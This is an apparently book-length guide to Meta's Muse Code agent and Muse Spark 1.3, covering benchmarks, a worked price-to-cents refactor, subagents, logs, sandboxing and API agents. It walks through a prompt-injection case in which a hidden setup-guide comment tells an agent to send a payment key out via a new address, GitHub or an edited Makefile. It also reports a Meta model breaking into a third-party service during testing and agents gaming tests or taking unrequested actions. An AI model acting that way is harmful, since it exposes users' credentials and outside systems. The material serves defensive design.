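By late November, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 37 at max on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. That score can't be compared with its 62 on the old index, because Artificial Analysis had replaced most of the tests with harder ones. The model hadn't become worse since September. Artificial Analysis had first replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with version 4.0, and the banking test, on which 1.3 had gained so much, with its own version of AutomationBench. Coding makes up a quarter of the current index, through Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a test of making changes to open-source projects.

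Muse Spark 1.3 now scores below the median of 44 for models in its price range on this index, three months after it came close to the top. New releases explain much of the fall in its ranking, but the new tests may also suit it less well. Artificial Analysis gives no current index score for xhigh.

Other rankings are more favourable. APXML, a site that collects benchmark results, listed 1.3 as seventh on LiveBench in late November, both overall and in agentic coding. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions to make memorised answers less useful. The model was tenth in Text Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. It was 24th in WebDev Arena, which does the same for web pages and apps, and 33rd in Agent Arena. APXML ranked it 17th overall and 23rd for coding.

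These positions depend partly on which models each site has tested and when. APXML ranks 1.3 fourth on an Artificial Analysis index of agent work but 66th on the main Intelligence Index. The fourth-place ranking probably dates from an older version of the tests. For a developer who builds websites, the WebDev Arena result is more useful than an overall rank because it comes from people judging that kind of work.

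DeepSWE has changed less than the Intelligence Index, but it no longer separates the strongest models well. GPT-6 Astra gained 4 points over Sol on the September version of the index, but only about 1 point on Datacurve's leaderboard, where it scored 74.1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 74.3 in Anthropic's own tests. Muse Spark 1.3 scored higher than both, at 75.4, but that hardly shows it is the better programmer. LLM Reference notes that Meta's newer Muse Wonder reached 78.8 at max, again in Meta's own test.

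## Running a coding task in Muse Code

The shop from the earlier examples stores its prices as floating-point numbers, which can't represent most decimal fractions exactly. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, and an invoice is sometimes off by a cent. The developer wants to store every price as a whole number of cents, which means changing forty files across the checkout, discounts, invoices, refunds, sales reports and supplier imports.

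The most detailed accounts of how Muse Code handles a coding task describe the August beta. Meta has since taken Muse Code out of beta and added features, so some commands and defaults may have changed. The best places to check them are the "Working with the agent", "Configuration and context" and "Extending and automating" pages of Meta's documentation.

### Installing and signing in

Meta's product page gives a one-line command that downloads and immediately runs an installation script. It is safer to read the script before running it. The script installs a program called `muse`, and `muse --version` shows the installed version. In *Meta Muse Code review*, written for the customer-support software company eesel, Kira (2026) lists macOS and Linux as the supported platforms and reports no mention of Windows in Meta's August documentation.

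The developer can sign in with `muse login` or supply a key from the Meta Model API. Docs.rs' *muse-codes 0.2.1*, the manual for an unofficial library that controls Muse Code, describes a browser sign-in in which the developer opens a web address and confirms a code. In August, some people gave up at this step. One complained that company firewalls block social media and that Meta's sign-in went through Facebook. People could log in by email without a Facebook or Instagram account, but Kira found two who stopped when Meta asked for a verification selfie. Another user signed in, but Muse Code then quit because it couldn't read the cursor position. That error suggests a problem with the terminal program, so trying a different one is a sensible first step.

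By October, Meta also offered subscriptions. These let Meta train on the customer's content by default, so a developer with private code should check that setting before opening the project.

The job should start from a fresh clone of the repository, on a new branch. The developer should also run the tests before the agent changes anything. Otherwise, the agent may spend time on existing failures unrelated to the task, or the developer may later blame the agent for them.

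### Choosing the model and reasoning level

Muse Code used Muse Spark 1.2 by default in August. On 12 October, Amplifying's *Muse Code*, a page that tracks the product, listed four models: Muse Wonder, Wonder Full, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Spark 1.2. Someone who follows an old guide or keeps an old configuration could easily run 1.2 by mistake. Nothing would visibly fail, so checking the selected model at the start of a session is worthwhile.

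Muse Spark 1.3 is a reasonable choice for changing forty files in much the same way, because the job is large but not especially difficult. Muse Wonder is stronger but costs more per token.

The reasoning level affects time as well as quality. Max takes roughly 20 seconds longer than xhigh to start answering. If each of 200 consecutive calls had that delay, max would add more than an hour. Calls vary, but most in a job like this lead to a small edit or a test run, so max makes more sense for the plan, where one bad decision can affect all forty files. An agent whose level is too low often starts editing before it has found every use of a function. Long pauses before trivial changes are a sign that the level is too high.

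### Trusting the workspace

The developer opens the project's folder in a terminal and types `muse`. On the first run, Muse Code asks whether to trust the workspace (the folder and its contents). If the developer agrees, Muse Code loads the repository's own skills, rules and hooks. Skills are written procedures for particular kinds of work, and rules are standing instructions. A hook is a command Muse Code runs automatically at a set point, such as a formatter that tidies a file after each edit.

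The shop's developer can trust the repository because colleagues wrote it. If a stranger had written it, that person would be giving the agent instructions and might have included commands that run on the developer's computer, so it would be better to read the files containing them before running the agent.

Kira reports that Muse Code doesn't load the project's skills, rules and hooks if the developer declines, but notes that Meta's documentation never explains what declining does. One way to test this would be to add a harmless rule, such as beginning every summary with the word "ledger", then decline and see whether the agent follows it. Declining also can't stop the agent from reading hostile text later in an ordinary file.

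Muse Code, like many coding agents, reads standing instructions from a text file called `AGENTS.md`. The shop's file could include the test command, the steps for starting the test database and a note that another team owns the tax code. These facts apply to every job, so the developer shouldn't have to type them each time. The file should be short, because it takes up part of the context window. It should also be up to date, because an outdated test command could cause the same failure in every new session.

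If the agent ignores the project's conventions altogether, Muse Code most likely never loaded them. For example, the agent might run the tests with a general command when the project has its own.

### Writing the request

For this job, the developer might write:

> Store all prices as whole cents instead of decimal numbers. Change the price function and its tests first. Keep existing function names and add no libraries. Don't change anything in `tax/`. It still expects decimal prices, so convert each price just before passing it there. Write the script that converts the prices in the database, but don't run it. If you can't tell which currency a file uses, leave it unchanged and list it in your summary. Run `make test` before you finish.

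The instruction about the tax code has to include the conversion from cents to euros. An agent told only to leave that folder alone could obey and still pass the tax code 1250 instead of 12.50, and the shop would then charge tax on €1,250.

Under the request, the agent also leaves a file unchanged and reports it if it can't identify the currency. It can then continue with the other thirty-nine files without waiting for an answer.

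### Checking the approach with /plan and /grill

Typing `/plan` before the task produces a plan that the developer has to approve before work begins. A useful plan for the shop would name the forty files, start with the shared price function, divide the rest of the work into tasks and include a test for each task. A plan like "Update price handling throughout the codebase" is too vague to check, so the developer should send it back for more detail.

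A missing file is the most valuable thing to look for. If the agent built its list by searching for calls to the price function, it may have overlooked a script that formats prices in the customer's browser without calling that function. The developer, who has seen the checkout page, might notice the omission in a minute.

A plan isn't worthwhile for the earlier single-function repair, because reading the plan would take longer than reading the edit. For a task involving forty files, spending ten minutes on the plan could easily save an afternoon.

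The `/grill` command then tests the plan until it "holds up", according to IT-Online. A good objection to this plan would be that multiplying every price by 100 is wrong for some currencies, because the Japanese yen has no smaller unit in use and the Kuwaiti dinar divides into 1,000 fils. Another would be that an old copy of the website might still be running when the database changes, and would show a €12.50 book at €1,250.

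`/grill` is most likely to be worthwhile for problems like these, because they affect stored data and payments, which are hard to correct afterwards. If the job were only to rename a function in forty files, the tests would catch most mistakes within minutes, and a long critique of the plan would mainly use up tokens.

`/grill` can't find problems that depend on facts outside the repository. For example, the shop's accountant might copy the sales report into a spreadsheet every Friday and need decimal prices there. Nothing in the code or tests would show this, so a person still has to read the plan after `/grill` has run.

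### Setting a stopping condition with /goal

With `/goal`, the agent keeps working until a condition holds. The command's usefulness depends almost entirely on how the developer words that condition. Agentpedia's *Meta Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, a guide for developers, points out that "tests pass" is a weaker condition than one that names a command and its expected exit code and requires a review of the changed files. An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, normally zero for success.

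For the shop, the condition could be that `make test` and `git diff --exit-code main -- tax/` both exit with zero. The second command compares the tax folder with the main branch and exits with zero only if the files Git tracks there are unchanged. The developer should also require the agent to keep all the existing tests and change them only where they expect a decimal price. Otherwise the agent could get `make test` to pass by deleting a failing test.

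Agentpedia applies the same reasoning to deploying software. "Deploy works" could mean only that the upload command finished. A better condition specifies the exact build and requires a check from outside that the service is healthy. If the build isn't specified, the check might pass by reaching the old version of the shop, which already worked.

If the agent can't meet a condition, it may keep trying anyway. Suppose one test contacts a payment company's practice server, and that server is down. No edit to the shop's code will make the test pass, but the developer may see the same failure again and again, or the same lines changing back and forth. It helps to tell the agent when to stop and report, such as after three attempts to fix the same failure.

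`/goal` suits jobs with quick, reliable checks. If the full test suite takes forty minutes, ten attempts would take most of a working day, so the agent should run a small group of relevant tests after each edit and the whole suite at the end. The command is poorly suited to tasks like making the checkout page look better, because an exit code can't show whether the page looks better.

All three commands came with Muse Code in August. Amplifying noted in October that workflow availability varies by build and platform, so if Muse Code doesn't recognise a command, the installed build may not include it. The developer can still ask in ordinary words for a plan, a list of the plan's weaknesses or a particular stopping condition, but Muse Code may not enforce the approval step.

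### How Muse Code divides the work

Agentpedia warns that background agents that last the whole session can also preserve a bad assumption for longer. For example, a background agent might wrongly decide in the morning that the supplier import is no longer in use. In the afternoon, the main agent could then leave those files out of both the price change and the tests.

The usual sign is a mistake that comes back after the developer has corrected it, or that appears in several unrelated places. Stating the correct fact in `AGENTS.md` and starting a new session is probably quicker than repeating the correction in the old one.

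When a job divides into several parts, Muse Code's main agent, or parent, automatically creates a subagent for each part. Each subagent gets its own worktree and can edit files there. In Meta's example, which Kira describes, the parent created six subagents, of which four ran at once and two waited in a queue.

Muse Code bases the number that can run at once on the computer it is running on, so the limit isn't always four. A small rented server may run fewer than a developer's workstation. The shop's job divides into six parts. If each took 20 minutes and four could run at once, all six would finish in 40 minutes instead of two hours, not counting merging time.

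The order in which the parts start can affect the total time when some take longer than others. Suppose the checkout takes 30 minutes and the other five parts take 10 minutes each. Everything finishes in 30 minutes if the checkout is among the first four parts to start, but in 40 if it has to wait 10 minutes for one of those to finish. When approving the plan, the developer can ask for the longest part to start first.

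Muse Code puts the worktrees in `.muse/worktrees/` inside the project. Each starts from the parent's latest commit, so it lacks any changes the parent hasn't committed. In the shop's case, the parent needs to finish the new price function and commit it before creating the subagents. Otherwise, all six subagents will start from the old function, and several may write their own replacements.

Files that Git doesn't track are missing too, often including installed libraries and the local settings file that holds the test database's password. Without them, a subagent's first test run will usually fail with a message about a missing library or setting. The project's instructions should therefore include a setup command that works in a fresh copy of the repository.

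Worktrees separate files but not the other resources that tests share. If two subagents use the same test database, one may empty a table while the other is reading it. Tests then seem to fail at random but pass when run alone. Giving each worktree its own database solves this, as does running those tests one at a time.

### Reviewing and merging the parts

Each subagent commits its work to its own branch, and the parent can then review the branches and merge them one by one. In Meta's example, the full test suite passed in the worktree of the subagent that repaired a bug, but one of those tests still failed on the parent's branch because the parent hadn't merged the repair yet. A developer who looks only at the main folder before the merge may think the agents have achieved nothing.

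Git reports a conflict when two branches change the same lines, but it can't detect two changes that are each sensible but don't work together. Suppose the discounts subagent changes `discounted_price` so that it returns cents. The invoices subagent is working from the earlier commit, where the function still returns euros, so it multiplies the result by 100. Each subagent's tests pass. After both merges, a book priced at €12.50 appears on the invoice at €1,250, and Git reports no conflict because the changes are in different files.

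The parent should run the full test suite after every merge, since a failure then points to the branch it just merged. If it merges all six branches first, a failure could come from any of them. For this job, the suite also needs at least one test that follows a price from the product page through a discount to the invoice, because tests of the separate parts would miss the fault.

Muse Code's cleanup setting for these worktrees is `remove_if_clean`. Judging by the name, a worktree left after the job may contain changes that its subagent never committed. `git worktree list` shows any that remain, and the developer should check them before deleting them. Until they are deleted, a search or test command that covers the whole project folder may include the extra copies and return duplicate results.

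A person still has to review the combined change. Forty files is a lot to read carefully, but most of the edits should look alike, which makes the unusual ones easier to spot. The refund code, payment code and database script deserve a full reading.

### Stopping a run

Pressing Esc interrupts the main agent's current turn, but subagents and background terminals keep running. This is easy to miss because the main conversation shows no activity, even though worktree files keep changing and usage keeps rising. The `/stop` command ends the background work as well.

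Suppose the developer realises halfway through that the shop will soon sell in yen. Pressing Esc and typing a correction might fix the parent's plan while four subagents keep multiplying by 100. Since all four are doing the wrong thing, the developer should use `/stop`, then check `subagent_status`, which lists the subagents, to confirm that none is still active before revising the plan. For a smaller correction, such as the wording of an error message, it would be less work to let them finish and change it afterwards.

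### The event log and crashed sessions

Muse Code records each session in a `session.jsonl` file, stored by date under `~/.local/share/muse/sessions/`. Each line describes one event, such as a model call, a tool call, an approval, an edit, the start of a subagent or an instruction to cancel. Muse Code adds new events to the end of the file and never rewrites earlier ones.

A developer can use the log to find out what happened in a long run without relying on the agent's summary. If the refunds code changes unexpectedly, the developer can look for the edit in the log and see what the agent read just before it. `muse trace inspect` examines the log, and `/export trajectory` makes a copy to share. The log is plain text and may include the contents of files the agent has opened, so it is wise to check it for passwords before sharing it.

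The log also lets a session continue after a crash. `muse resume` reads the events in order, rebuilds the conversation and closes the interrupted turn. The agent recovers its history, including the approved plan and earlier test results.

But a log can't always show whether the last action took effect. If the computer loses power while Muse Code is writing a new version of the refunds file, the log will contain the request to write the file but no result. The file might be unchanged, fully updated or, depending on how the write works, partly changed. According to Kira, Muse Code records the outcome of such a write as unknown and tells the agent to check the file before trying again. Meta's documentation warns that resuming "does not de-duplicate work that was in flight".

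Writing the same complete file twice would often do no harm, unless someone had edited it in the meantime. But if the agent was adding a line to a list of changes, a repeat would add the line twice. If it was running the script that converts the shop's database, a repeat could multiply every price by 100 again, so that €12.50 became 125,000 cents instead of 1,250. The script should record that it has run and exit if it is started again. It is safer still to tell the agent not to run the script at all, as the request does.

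After a crash, the developer should run `git status` in the main folder and in each remaining worktree before letting the agent continue. This shows uncommitted changes and unfinished merges, but not changes to a database or another outside service.

A log also can't undo an agent's changes. Kira describes a different company's agent, built on eesel, that overwrote a retailer's tracking document instead of adding to it, erasing its history. People could use the record of the agent's actions to reconstruct what had happened, but only after the damage was done. With regular commits, the shop's developer can restore an earlier version as well as see what changed.

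### Running Muse Code without supervision

The command `muse exec`, followed by a request in quotation marks, runs the agent with nobody at the keyboard. A company might use it to attempt a repair whenever the nightly tests fail. The command usually runs in a pipeline, a series of automated steps on a server, and reads its API key from a setting called `META_API_KEY`.

No one can approve an action during such a run, so the developer has to set the permissions in advance. According to Docs.rs, Muse Code allows or blocks each action under its existing policy and only records the decision afterwards. The request also has to answer likely questions, such as which currency a file uses, because the agent will get no reply if it stops to ask.

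*Muse Code*, a guide from E2B, which rents out disposable computing environments, gives a complete example of a pipeline. The pipeline creates a temporary machine with Muse Code installed, clones a repository onto it and asks the agent to add error handling to all of the project's API endpoints. It then prints the `git diff` output and deletes the machine. The example uses `--yolo`, which turns off approvals and Muse Code's own sandbox and automatically trusts the workspace. That may be acceptable on a disposable machine that holds nothing valuable, but it would be dangerous in a pipeline that runs on code submitted by strangers, because the agent would treat their `AGENTS.md` as instructions.

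The last two steps of the example can lose work. Plain `git diff` shows uncommitted edits to tracked files, but it leaves out new files and anything the agent has committed. If subagents committed their work to their own branches, the output could be empty even though they succeeded. A real pipeline should also check `git status` and the list of branches, then save the changes and the session log elsewhere before it deletes the machine. The example gives the machine a ten-minute lifetime, which might be enough for a small repair but not for forty files.

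The `--max-model-steps` flag limits the number of steps, so a run that keeps repeating the same steps eventually ends. The developer can choose the limit by first watching a similar task. If that took 120 steps, a cap of 200 leaves room to recover from mistakes. A run that reaches its cap may have changed only some of the files it needed to, so the pipeline should treat it as a failure. The pipeline should also run the tests itself after every job, rather than search the agent's summary for the word "passed".

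With `--json`, Muse Code prints its events as structured data that another program can read during a run. An unofficial library documented on Docs.rs reads these events. Meta hadn't published a description of the format, so the library's developer worked it out from captured output of version 0.2.1. An update can therefore break a program that reads these events, so it is safer to keep one tested version of Muse Code in the pipeline and upgrade it deliberately.

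In the August format, event IDs look unique but restart from the same value in every session, so a database that identifies events by ID alone will mix up events from different runs. It needs to store the session's stream ID with each event. The output also contained no token counts, so a pipeline couldn't use it to stop a run that was becoming too expensive.

A team can test most of this without credentials by using `--provider echo` to check that the pipeline starts Muse Code, reads its events and saves the log. This mode doesn't test whether the server can run the agent's commands. In August, every shell command failed with an environment error on a Linux machine without a working copy of bubblewrap, the program Muse Code uses for its sandbox. A small real task, such as correcting one line and running one test, would expose this problem before the first overnight job.

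When a run fails in an unfamiliar way, there may be little public advice about it. Amplifying's October count found only 568 public GitHub commits credited to Muse Code, and 83 of the 100 it sampled came from a single repository. The count excludes private work, so it is a poor measure of how many people use the product. But the shortage of public examples makes the team's own saved logs more valuable, especially logs of successful runs, which can be compared with the failed one.

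## Limiting what the agent can do

The shop's agent might try to delete the database table that holds every past order. Training may have taught the model to ask first, but if the agent's database account doesn't have permission to delete tables, the deletion will fail regardless of what the model has learned.

Training a model to resist hidden instructions only makes an attack less likely to succeed. If a model resists a hidden instruction 99% of the time, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. An attacker can easily make that many attempts by planting the same text in hundreds of public repositories. A correctly configured software limit applies every time. Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce these limits to two questions, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?", and recommend that the operating system enforce the answer to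 the first.

### What Meta trained the model to avoid

Meta trained Muse Spark 1.3 to confirm before taking consequential actions. Wang says the model also resists prompt injection better and has new safeguards against irreversible steps.

Prompt injection is hard to resist because some instructions in a project's files are legitimate. For example, a README may include an instruction to run `make setup` before the tests, and a good agent follows it even though the user didn't write it. The model therefore has to judge whether each instruction serves the user's request, and a careful attacker will disguise a hostile instruction as an ordinary setup step.

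Judging whether an action is irreversible can require information that the model doesn't have. Deleting a build folder is harmless because one command recreates it. Deleting a table called `prices_old` might be just as harmless, or it might destroy the only record of what customers paid last year.

Meta doesn't appear to have published figures for how well 1.3 does any of this. It did publish a safety report for Muse Spark 1.1, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, loss of control, and misuse and prompt injection in agent work. The prompt-injection tests for that model included AgentDojo and ART. In AgentDojo, an agent does office tasks while some of the data it reads contains planted instructions. ART, from the security company Gray Swan, uses attacks from a public contest.

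Results for 1.1 are weak evidence about 1.3, which has had two further rounds of training. A useful report on 1.3 would include the share of attacks that succeeded, how many tries the attacker had, and how much ordinary work the model still completed under the same conditions. The last figure matters because a model that ignored every instruction it found in a file could get a perfect score against attacks, but it would also ignore a README that explains how to run the project's tests.

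When Meta released the max reasoning level, it apparently also didn't say which risks its extra safety testing had covered or what the testing found. The testing probably covered cybersecurity, because longer reasoning can help a model attack a system as well as repair one. Customers still can't tell whether the model resists hidden instructions better at max than at xhigh.

### The breach during testing

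In August, a Meta model broke into another company's service during testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Meta said the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" and compared the incident to earlier ones at other companies. Meta blamed its evaluation partner for mistakenly giving the model internet access, Moon (2026) reported in Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, citing The Information, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that Meta had promised a full post-mortem.

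The incident shows how much depended on the barrier around the cybersecurity test. Once the barrier failed, 1.1's training didn't keep the model away from a real company. But such tests usually ask a model to attack something, so the incident doesn't show that 1.1 would break into a company during a coding job.

Four weeks later, Wang told Axios that Meta had "not yet had to pause" any work. By mid-September, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed Muse, its personal agent, for safety reasons, according to the headline of ClawBeat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Safety Without Asking Rivals to Pause* (2026). Both statements can be true, since a company can postpone a product without stopping work on its models.

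### What Muse Code prevents by default

Muse Code enables approvals and a sandbox by default. The sandbox is a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces on every command the agent runs. The details below come from Kira's account of the August beta.

Inside the sandbox, a command can write only to the workspace and a temporary folder. A badly written clean-up command might therefore damage the project, but it can't change files outside those two locations. Muse Code enforces this with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.

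The `.git`, `.muse` and `.agents` folders inside the workspace are also read-only. They hold the project's history and the agent's configuration and memory. If the agent could write to `.git`, it could add a hook that would run outside the sandbox the next time the developer made a commit. With write access to `.muse`, it might be able to loosen its own restrictions. Subagents do commit their work, so Muse Code presumably makes those commits itself or allows them as an exception.

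Kira's list of protected folders doesn't include `AGENTS.md`, which normally sits in the project's main folder. An agent that had followed a hostile instruction could probably copy it into that file, and Muse Code would then load the instruction at the start of every later session. The developer should review changes to `AGENTS.md` as carefully as changes to the payment code.

Network access goes through a proxy, a program that passes connections on or blocks them. When a command tries to reach a new combination of host, port and protocol, Muse Code stops it for review. Installing a library from the usual package registry might trigger one review, after which further downloads from the same place should go through.

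Muse Code also refuses to run a shell command if it can't confirm that the sandbox is active. This can be a nuisance, but it's safer than Claude Code's default. According to Anthropic, if Claude Code's sandbox can't start, it shows a warning and runs commands without one. Nobody would see that warning during an overnight run. Muse Code's check has a weak point on macOS, where it confirms that Seatbelt is working only once, at the start of a session.

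### When the agent has to ask

The `--approval-mode` setting has three values: `on-request` (the default), `untrusted` and `never`. OpenAI's Codex uses the same names. In Codex, `untrusted` requires approval for any command that isn't on a short list of safe ones, `on-request` lets the model request approval when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, and `never` turns off approval requests. If Muse Code works the same way, `untrusted` is the sensible choice for a stranger's repository, and `never` would remove the approval requests but leave the sandbox in place.

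Muse Code splits a compound command into stages and reviews each one. For example, the agent might propose one command that runs the tests, deletes the old build and uploads the new one. If the developer rejects the upload, Muse Code runs none of the stages, not even the tests, so the old build isn't deleted without a new one to replace it.

Approval requests only work if the person reads them. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The answers are self-reported, and the survey didn't measure how often harm followed, but it suggests that careful developers pay more attention to the code an agent writes than to the actions it takes. Discussing their personal agent in Axios' *Meta debuts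 Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's executives warned that people who have to approve every small action start approving by reflex.

Muse Code has an approval judge that automatically reviews calls that would otherwise go to the developer for approval. This should leave the developer with fewer requests, making them more likely to read each one. But the judge can make mistakes, and if it is a language model, the text that misled the agent might mislead it too. For work involving payments or customer data, a developer can turn the judge off with `--approval-judge off` and answer every request themselves.

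A team can't easily write its own standing rules, such as always blocking a particular command. In August, Kira found no published format for allow and deny rules and no description of where Muse Code stores them.

### A hidden instruction, step by step

The shop's developer downloads a small open-source project that rounds prices in different currencies and asks Muse Code to get its tests running. Somebody has hidden a comment in the project's set-up guide. It doesn't appear on the web page where people normally read the guide, but it is in the file the agent opens. The comment contains an instruction, disguised as a licence check, to send the contents of a file in the developer's home folder to a web address. That file holds the key to the shop's payment account.

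A developer doesn't know who wrote a project, so they decline to trust the workspace. That should keep out any instructions in the project's rules, skills or hooks. But this project has an instruction in an ordinary document, which the agent reads while looking for the test command.

The model now has to recognise the instruction in the comment as an attack. If Meta's training has worked, the agent ignores the comment, carries on with the tests and mentions the comment in its summary. This may well stop most attacks, but Meta has given no figure.

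If the model is fooled and tries to read the key, the sandbox probably won't stop it, because read-only access to the rest of the computer still lets the agent open files there. The software blog Arrange Act Assert makes the same point about Claude Code, saying that a process that can read credentials and reach the network can do serious damage without writing anything. Claude Code has a setting that blocks named credential files and removes sensitive environment variables before each command. Kira doesn't mention an equivalent in Muse Code.

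Once the agent has read the key, its next request sends the key to Meta's servers, and the key may also be saved in the session's event log. This is far less serious than sending it to a thief, but a company with strict rules about credentials would have to replace the key.

The agent then tries to send the key to the address in the comment. Muse Code hasn't connected to that address before, so it holds the connection for review. This layer should stop the theft, because a developer who asked only for some tests to run has no reason to approve an unknown address. However, someone in a hurry might approve one with a name like "licence-check".

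The attacker might avoid the question by using a destination the developer has already approved, such as GitHub, from which many projects download code. Docker's *Policies*, part of the documentation for its agent sandboxes, warns that allowing a domain as broad as `github.com` gives access to everything on it, including content written by users. If the agent can log in to GitHub, it could post the key in a public comment without contacting a new host. It is safer to approve the narrowest address that works, such as a package registry, and to keep a GitHub login with write access away from the agent.

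The theft could also happen later. The agent can write to the project's `Makefile`, the file that defines commands such as `make test`. If it adds a line that sends the key, that line takes effect when the developer next runs `make test` in an ordinary terminal, outside the sandbox. Settings for automated builds carry the same risk, because those builds run on a server that may have its own secrets. Docker's *Workspace trust* recommends treating files that an agent has changed like a contribution from an untrusted stranger and reviewing them before anyone runs them. Its list of files to check includes build files, editor settings and hidden files, which are easy to skip when the interesting changes are in the source code.

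The most reliable protection is to keep anything worth stealing out of reach. The developer could open unknown projects under a separate user account that can't read the home folder, and use a test key that can't move real money.

### Switching the protections off

The `--yolo` option switches off all of these protections. In the case above, a hostile `AGENTS.md` would become part of the agent's instructions, the agent could change any file that the developer can, and nothing would hold the connection to the unknown address. Only the model's own judgement could prevent the comment from exposing the payment key. Meta's documentation, as Kira quotes it, warns against ever using the option on a computer "with access to real credentials or infrastructure".

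People use it anyway because approvals make unattended work difficult. Often, turning off only the approval prompts is enough. A nightly job could run with `--approval-mode never` and the sandbox still on if a script installs the project's libraries before the agent starts. Otherwise, the agent may need to connect to a new network destination when nobody is there to approve it.

Using `--yolo` is reasonable on an isolated, temporary machine, because the machine's isolation replaces the sandbox. If the agent deletes everything, the developer can start another machine. But E2B points out that its machines can reach the open internet by default, so the isolation protects the developer's own computer without stopping the agent from sending out data from the rented one. That data includes the API key that Muse Code uses to reach Meta and, if the job needs it, the shop's source code.

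The machine should therefore hold only what the job needs. Its API key should be one the team uses for nothing else, so that cancelling it doesn't disrupt other work. The machine should be able to connect only to Meta's API and the few other places the job requires. Docker's sandboxes have a setting for this called Locked Down, which blocks every connection the user hasn't explicitly allowed. The more convenient Balanced setting already allows package managers and code hosts, so it leaves the GitHub route open. Docker also logs the hosts each sandbox tries to reach, and an unfamiliar name among the blocked requests is a good reason to read the agent's work more closely.

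Isolation no longer protects other machines once the agent's changes are copied to them. A `Makefile` changed on a disposable machine is as dangerous as one changed anywhere else, so someone still has to review the changes before running them outside that machine.

### What API customers have to supply

Customers of the Meta Model API get none of Muse Code's protections, because their own software carries out the tool calls. A program that passes every requested command straight to a shell gives the model the same freedom as `--yolo`, even if nobody chose to allow that. The model keeps its trained habits, but these also depend on the customer's software. For example, a program that can't pass the model's confirmation requests to a person may automatically reply "continue".

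Meta's personal agent is a different product, but its design is a useful pattern. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes a system designed on the assumption that the agent may be under attack. The harness and the agent's tools run in an isolated container, where even an administrator account has no special rights over the rest of the machine. The services that protect the user run outside the container. Separate models check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and other threats. The agent never sees real credentials, and all contact with the outside world passes through a component called Sentinel, which the agent can't override.

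Meta still expects some attacks to succeed. It offers up to $130,000 to anyone who reports a successful prompt injection that affects a single user.

A small company can apply the same ideas with a much simpler setup. For example, an agent that answers customers and handles refunds could request each refund by order number from a separate service. That service would hold the payment key, look up the order, check the amount and make the payment. A hostile message from a customer might still cause the model to request a refund, but the model couldn't reveal the key because it never had access to it.

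The service also needs rules about which requests to allow. Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or sends it to the user. Axios reports that users can grant read and write access separately and limit a permission to one task, transaction or period of time. For the shop, looking up an order could be automatic, a refund below €20 could go through once per order, and anything larger could wait for an employee. These limits belong in the service's code, because the model might follow a customer's message over an instruction that forbids refunds above €20.

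When an employee approves a refund, the approval should apply only to that exact order and amount. If the service records only that somebody clicked "yes", the agent could get approval for €25 and then request €250. The employee should also see the details the service looked up, because the agent's summary may repeat whatever misled the agent.

Actions that reach other people need the most care, because a backup can't undo them. Kira describes a restaurant chain's agent that emailed a report nobody had asked for. Requiring approval before sending could have stopped the email.

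## Building an agent on the Meta Model API

A company should call the Meta Model API directly when its agent has to work inside the company's own systems at any hour and serve customers who don't use a terminal, as a shop's refund agent does. The API also makes sense when an agent needs tools unrelated to code, or when the company wants its own software to approve and log every action.

For work on a repository, Muse Code is usually the better starting point, because it already has the sandbox, worktrees and session log that an API customer would have to build. Developers can also connect an existing coding agent, such as OpenCode or Anthropic's Claude Code, to Meta's API instead of building one. Most of these agents need only an address, an API key and a model name.

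In July, only developers in the United States could use the API (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026, *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API*). Meta has since opened the API to more countries, but still called it a public preview after releasing Muse Spark 1.3.

### Choosing a request format

The API accepts requests in three formats: OpenAI's Responses and Chat Completions, and Anthropic's Messages. According to Meta, all three give access to the same models with the same key at the same price per token. They differ mainly in what carries over from one request to the next.

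| Format | Conversation history | The model's earlier reasoning | Software it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | Meta's servers keep it, or the program resends it | Carries over if the program is set up for it | OpenAI's software library, OpenCode, new agents |
| Chat Completions | The program resends it | Lost after each response | LangChain, LlamaIndex and older OpenAI-style programs |
| Messages | The program resends it | May carry over in "thinking blocks" | Anthropic's software library, Claude Code |

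Meta's *Chat completion*, a guide from July, recommends the Chat Completions format for single questions and simple conversations, and Responses for agents. Suppose the shop's agent works out on its third turn that a fault must be in the supplier import, because only one supplier's prices are wrong. With Chat Completions, the agent can see on its fourth turn which file it opened and what the file contained, but not the reasoning that led it there. It may repeat that reasoning, which uses time and tokens, or look for the fault elsewhere. No error message appears, so the developer could easily blame the model.

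The same mistake is possible within OpenCode, which can connect to Meta through either of two adapters. The `@ai-sdk/openai` adapter uses Responses and can carry reasoning over. The simpler `@ai-sdk/openai-compatible` adapter can't carry reasoning over or send PDFs directly.

Messages is mainly for people who already have Anthropic-style software. Unlike Responses, it has no setting that lets Meta's servers keep the conversation history. LiteLLM's *Meta 模型 API*, a Chinese version of its documentation, describes passing Messages requests to Meta without converting them to another format, which preserves features such as thinking blocks. That suggests reasoning can carry over, but Meta promises this only for Responses, so it is worth testing.

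Most tools take `api.meta.ai/v1` as the address, but Claude Code takes `api.meta.ai`, presumably because it adds the rest of the path itself. Much of Meta's detailed guidance dates from July and uses 1.1 in its examples. On launch day, LiteLLM listed 1.3 as working in all three formats. Vercel, which resells access to many models, still offered 1.3 in all three in late November.

### A bug-fixing agent, step by step

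The shop receives a bug report that a £1,200 desk from its London supplier went on sale for £1.20. A developer writes a test that imports the supplier's price list and expects the right price. The test fails, as expected. The developer now wants a small agent that works on a disposable copy of the repository to find the cause, propose a fix and run the tests.

The agent needs four tools. `search_code` finds text in the repository, `read_file` returns a file, `replace_text` makes an edit and `run_tests` runs the test suite. The program describes each one to the model in a structured form:

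```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "search_code",
  "description": "Find lines containing an exact piece of text. Returns up to 50 matches with file names and line numbers.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"text": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["text"]
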